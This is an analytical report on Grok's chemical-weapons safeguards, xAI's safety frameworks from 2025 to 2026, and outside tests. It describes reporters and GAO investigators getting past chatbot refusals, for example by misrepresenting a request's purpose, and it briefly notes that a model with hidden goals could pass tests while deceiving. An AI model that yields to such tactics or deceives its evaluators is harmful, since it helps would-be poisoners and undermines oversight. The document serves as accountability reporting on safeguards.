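Some people who take the dangers of AI very seriously were unmoved by the reports about Grok 4. They argued that whether future AI systems escape human control depends on how capable the systems are and has almost nothing to do with a chatbot's refusals. In their view, refusals mostly spare the company embarrassment, and a company could not be negligent for leaving out the safeguards of the time because they had no effect. Some even thought refusals slightly harmful, since a model that always complies may be more useful to researchers who want AI to help supervise other AI. Others made the more familiar argument that people can find the information elsewhere.

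The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* takes a milder form of this view. It attacks the August framework mainly for its treatment of systems that deceive their operators. It calls xAI's measures against misuse disappointing but much less important, since they affect only a fraction of the misuse risks.

The argument about control is reasonable in itself, but it has little bearing on the chemical-weapons reports. A nerve agent released in a station could kill hundreds of people without threatening humanity's survival. Somebody who cares only about extinction can consistently ignore such an attack, but xAI had told the public that it would not, and had set its own threshold for a catastrophe at more than one hundred deaths.

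Defenders of the criticism pointed to xAI's own position. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a review of what four developers had published, observes that xAI, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acknowledged that its most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and said that it relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. xAI reported filters against biological and chemical weapons requests, but did not explain what they were or how well they worked. If those safeguards failed easily, xAI had failed at what it was trying to do, and either did not know or had misdescribed the result. xAI could have argued that safeguards were only for show, but it never did.

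This reply is convincing, but only on whether xAI did what it said it was doing, which doesn't depend on how dangerous the answers were. The statements it relies on date from August, after the July tests, but xAI had already written in February that it trained Grok "to robustly refuse" highly harmful requests. How much Grok's answers would have helped anyone is a separate question, and the sceptics have some evidence for their view of it.

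### What a laboratory trial found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

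The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and novices could not easily spot the errors. This is evidence against the idea that hundreds of pages of instructions from a chatbot amount to a weapon. It also suggests that written plans, like those in Anthropic's trials, overstate what people can do in the lab.

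AI may still have helped people in the trial. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. They also warned against treating the result as a worst case, because both models and users were improving.

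The trial provides very little evidence about chemical weapons. Participants had more trouble than expected assembling DNA and producing the virus, and neither task has a close counterpart in making a chemical weapon. Chemistry has its own practical obstacles, including danger to the person doing the work, and a chatbot's written advice might be either more or less helpful with those than with the biological tasks. The trial did not include Grok. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so they could not measure whether AI helps people obtain them. Ekenstam said that Grok had given him a full list of suppliers, but the trial did not test how useful such a list would be.

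## xAI's later policies and outside tests, August 2025 to December 2026

xAI's Risk Management Framework, published on 20 August 2025, set the company's first numerical limit that applied to chemical weapons. xAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had written a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

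The limit is looser than it sounds. If a model answers 5% of restricted requests and each rewording counts as an independent try, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, or much higher if the user finds a jailbreak that works on every request. xAI did not say in the framework whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, or how many of the restricted questions were about chemistry. If fewer than 1 in 20 were about chemistry, a model could answer all the chemistry questions, refuse the rest and still pass.

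xAI's "basic refusal policy" was to train and instruct its models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm. xAI also used AI-powered filters that checked conversations for five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, and returned a brief refusal when they detected one. The steps were planning, getting around supply controls, materials, theory and methods. The last two concern only pathogens. The important step for chemical weapons is materials, which covers acquiring or producing Schedule 1 chemicals or their precursors. Schedule 1 is the most tightly controlled list in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

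The filters matter more than the refusal policy because they respond to the subject of a conversation, not the user's stated purpose, and few people who want a nerve agent will say why they want it.

xAI also counted public scrutiny as a way of finding risks. It pointed out that most people use chatbots in private, where nobody else can report abuse, and offered Grok's public conversations on X as a partial remedy. The company monitors them and called this "an accelerant" for identifying and reducing risks. Ekenstam's thread had apparently reached the company in this way, but monitoring of X cannot catch what users keep private.

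xAI wrote in a parenthesis that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data", and it has repeated the sentence in every version since. This could be true, since a model trained on the internet will have processed many examples of people and other chatbots declining to help with crimes. But Grok 3 gave out chemical-weapons guidance, so any such tendency was too weak to prevent it, whether or not the model had the refusal training that xAI described in its February draft. The claim might still hold if "malicious" covers only requests from people who say they want to kill, and not the same question asked neutrally. Outsiders cannot check, because xAI cited no test of a model without safety training.

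### The Grok 4 model card and Stein-Perlman's criticism

In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the framework and the new Grok 4 model card. He runs AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices. By his account, xAI reported that Grok 4 had strong capabilities in biology and chemistry. The company said the model answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, even with jailbreaks, and credited its prompting for the result. Its answer rate was 14% on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI systems that act on a user's behalf.

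Stein-Perlman could not reconcile the low figures with what he saw. After xAI had announced the safeguards, Grok 4 still complied with a one-sentence request about a well-known nerve agent, without a jailbreak. About a week later it refused, and his quick tests suggested that xAI was now filtering certain words and that the model sometimes declined on its own. He guessed that xAI's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because each one stated a wish to do harm. That would also explain how xAI could believe its models naturally refuse.

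His main objection on misuse was that xAI reported no red teaming of the safeguards it said it relied on. A user who finds one jailbreak that works everywhere can use it every time, even if the model does well on a fixed list of questions. He also found no plan for detecting and responding to new attacks, and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such plans.

Stein-Perlman was harshest about other parts of the framework. xAI would accept a model that lied on just under half the questions in MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict its own beliefs. He called this "crazy", partly because a model with hidden goals could behave well during tests. He also did not believe xAI's statement that its security could stop a motivated non-state group from stealing its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him. When Stein-Perlman republished the post a week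 later, xAI had not replied, and he had heard no disagreement from anyone else.

Stein-Perlman also preserved a paragraph that xAI deleted from the model card a day or two after publication, without announcing the deletion or changing the date on the card. According to the paragraph, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Grok 4 without its safeguards and found a "plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in creating a chemical or biological weapon. The institute found the same of other companies' leading models. xAI gave no reason for the deletion, and the institute may simply have objected to the wording.

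The deleted finding has no numbers and does not separate chemistry from biology, but it is more informative than most of what xAI left in. If it is right, Grok 4 was about as capable of helping a would-be poisoner as its rivals, and the large differences that testers found between the models came from their safeguards.

### The frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI has since replaced the August framework twice, under the new name Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI (2025) dated the first replacement 30 December, two days before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect, and declared that it complied with the act. The second, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and follows the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

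| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that trigger heightened safeguards | those with a foreseeable, non-trivial risk of mass violence or use of weapons of mass destruction | the same | those that demonstrate intent to develop, use or spread such weapons |
| Limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | fewer than 1 in 20 | fewer than 1 in 20 | none stated |
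| Restricted steps towards a weapon | listed | listed | not listed |
| Exception for information that is easy to find | yes | yes | no |
| Harm in focus | more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | no figure |
| Law or code named | none | California's act | the EU code |

The December text is mostly the August text with California's definition of catastrophe added. It keeps the filters, the passage about X and the limit of 1 in 20. xAI also attached a disclosure about its training data, which shows that the February draft did not apply to Grok 4. The draft covered only systems not yet in development when xAI published it, and xAI had begun training Grok 4 in or around September 2024. Of the models in the disclosure, only Grok 4.1, which xAI began training around May 2025, was late enough for the draft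 to apply.

In the June text, xAI made its clearest published statement on chemical weapons, that its models apply heightened safeguards to requests to "enable or inform the synthesis of common chemical warfare agents". This plainly covers what Ekenstam reported sixteen months earlier. xAI also dropped the exception for information available through an internet search, which had been the widest loophole in the earlier versions.

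In other respects the June framework is weaker. The general rule now applies to prompts that "demonstrate intent", whereas in earlier versions it applied to requests that posed a foreseeable risk. A user who hides their purpose could be refused under the older rule but not the newer one, although the sentence about synthesis may cover some of these cases. xAI still promises refusal training, system prompt instructions and filters on CBRN topics, but it adds "as appropriate" and no longer specifies which topics the filters cover.

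xAI made firmer promises about procedure in exchange. It will assess each serious risk before releasing a model to the public, release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and repeat the full exercise at least once a year. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without publishing any of them. There is something to be said for this, since a single answer rate is easy to game and a company should be able to weigh other evidence. xAI may also have given regulators details that it left out of the public text. For everyone else, the August and December frameworks contained a commitment that a tester with enough questions could have tried to check, and the June framework does not.

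The June text still lists comments on X as a way of learning about incidents, and adds internal testing, automated monitoring, reports from employees, and feedback from users through "appropriate reporting channels". A working channel of that kind would have helped Ekenstam. None of the three versions mentions the chemical-weapons reports of February 2025.

### LBC's investigation of January 2026

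A few weeks after xAI published the December framework, the British radio station LBC got Grok to explain how to make ricin, chlorine gas and nitrogen mustard, and how to weaponise anthrax. Henrys reported in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* that the process took less than five minutes. Grok identified some details as restricted and steered towards other topics, but the reporters found its safeguards easy to get past.

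The article is undated but dates from the second half of January 2026, because Henrys mentions a statement about X that the prime minister made in the House of Commons "last Wednesday", after the regulator Ofcom had announced an investigation of the platform. RUSI, the defence think tank that supplied one of the experts, had put a short notice online by 23 January, titled *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*.

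Ricin and nitrogen mustard are both on Schedule 1. According to xAI's description, its filters should have blocked detailed help with producing them, whatever purpose the user gave. Requests about chlorine are harder to filter because it is an ordinary industrial chemical and is not on the schedules. LBC did not publish its conversations or say which version of Grok it used, so readers cannot tell whether the filters failed or were never active on that version.

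Unlike the coverage of February 2025, the investigation included comments from people who know about chemical weapons. Experts told LBC that the guidance on ricin could cause serious harm, including to the person following it. Lennie Phillips of RUSI, who had investigated chemical attacks in Syria for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, was the most worried. He said that Grok took "the mystery" out of laboratory work for people who had believed they needed special facilities. He also thought its answers made would-be poisoners less likely to be caught, so more people might try.

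James Milnes, a former chemical-weapons specialist at the Ministry of Defence and NATO, thought most of the knowledge had been available for years and that the real constraints were intent, access to materials and practical competence. He said AI speeds up learning but does not replace capability. Alexander Ghionis of the University of Sussex added that fluent, confident descriptions can make a weapon seem feasible much faster than they make it feasible.

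These judgements are compatible, because Phillips was talking mainly about who might try and whether they would be caught, and Milnes about who would succeed. A person who tries and fails can still poison himself or a neighbour. None of the experts told LBC that following Grok's instructions would produce a working weapon, and none quantified how much they would help.

LBC put similar requests to three other chatbots. According to its article *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism*, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot gave nothing a weapon-maker could use, and Claude ended the conversation. The comparison is informal, since LBC did not say how many attempts it made, but it is consistent with the audits of early 2025.

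Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, attributed the difference to the models' written instructions. He said Grok's rules required it to refuse when a user showed clear intent to build a weapon, while Claude's required it to withhold information that could be used for one. Hall is a lawyer, and written instructions are only one of the safeguards. But the difference he described is real, and xAI's June framework later put more weight on intent.

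The British government called the findings "deeply concerning", said xAI was failing to act responsibly "yet again", and told the company it expected immediate and robust action, but did not name a penalty. Hall said Parliament had not really been thinking about AI when it passed the Online Safety Act, and thought Ofcom would eventually need the power to regulate system prompts. X and xAI did not comment before publication, apart from an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

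### The GAO's covert tests

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms that spring. They randomly assigned two platforms to planning a bombing and two to planning an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced a plan in under 12 hours. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) dates the tests to May.

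The GAO did not test chemical weapons, but its results are relevant because they show how safeguards failed. Each platform at some point refused, removed material or suspended an account, but the investigators got past each platform's safeguards with common techniques. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions mistakes in the plans, including misplaced roads in one and overlooked walls in another. The GAO still judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

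Readers cannot use the report to rank Grok because the GAO ran each platform once, gave the platforms different tasks and did not disclose which one produced which plan. The report does show a limit of LBC's comparison, since a chatbot that refuses a reporter for a few minutes may still give way to an investigator with most of a day. The safeguards of all four companies did. Safeguards that take several hours to defeat instead of five minutes are still useful because many people would give up sooner, but they don't protect against someone patient.

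The companies replied that the test had no control group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have worked as well. The objection is fair. GAO said that the information was not new, and that the platforms' contribution was to assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. But it estimated the time saved without measuring how long people would take to do the same task by ordinary search.

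SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, and the GAO refers to the company as SpaceXAI. The company also objected that the investigators had used a paid American account, which it said carries a "lower risk profile" and has different moderation rules. But an attacker in the United States can buy a subscription too, although the payment leaves a trail that an anonymous account may not. The reply also suggests that Grok's safeguards vary by user. xAI's frameworks had allowed for different controls for different kinds of user, and gave large businesses and vetted partners as examples.

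SpaceXAI also told the GAO that it works diligently to improve safety with each release. Google said that the tests had used earlier models. Anthropic could not verify the findings, but accepted that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, plans hearings on AI risks. According to Raw Story, she wants a law to block the release of models without adequate safeguards.

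### xAI's position at the end of 2026

The broadest comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. xAI came seventh of nine, with a failing grade overall. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Both xAI's rank and its grade had fallen since the December 2025 edition, in which it came fourth of eight with a grade in the D range (Fortune, 2025).

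The institute gave xAI a D for its safety framework, a D for sharing information and an F for governance and accountability. These grades cover much more than weapons, including plans for controlling future AI systems, on which no company scored above a D+. They reflect how outside experts judge a company's overall practices and don't measure how often Grok answers questions about nerve agents. The reviewers also criticized the leading companies, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

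According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the National Security Agency conducted a classified review in November 2024 and found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in other models, including Claude. The review came before Grok 3, and the concerns may have been unrelated to weapons advice. The Pentagon later announced that it looked forward to putting Grok on its official AI platform.

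xAI withdrew Grok 3 from its API in May 2026, so outside testers can no longer send the model questions that way. Its successors have come with less documentation than xAI's policies might lead one to expect. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July, about a week after the June framework took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken California's act by publishing no transparency report alongside the model, according to Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The center's director is Dan Hendrycks, who defended xAI's testing in 2025 as its safety adviser, so its newsletter is an unlikely place for a gratuitous attack on the company.

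The allegation fits a change in xAI's commitments, though it is not a legal finding. In August and December 2025, the company said it might share its main benchmark results with "relevant audiences" when it released a major model. In June 2026, it said only that it would document the results of its risk assessments.
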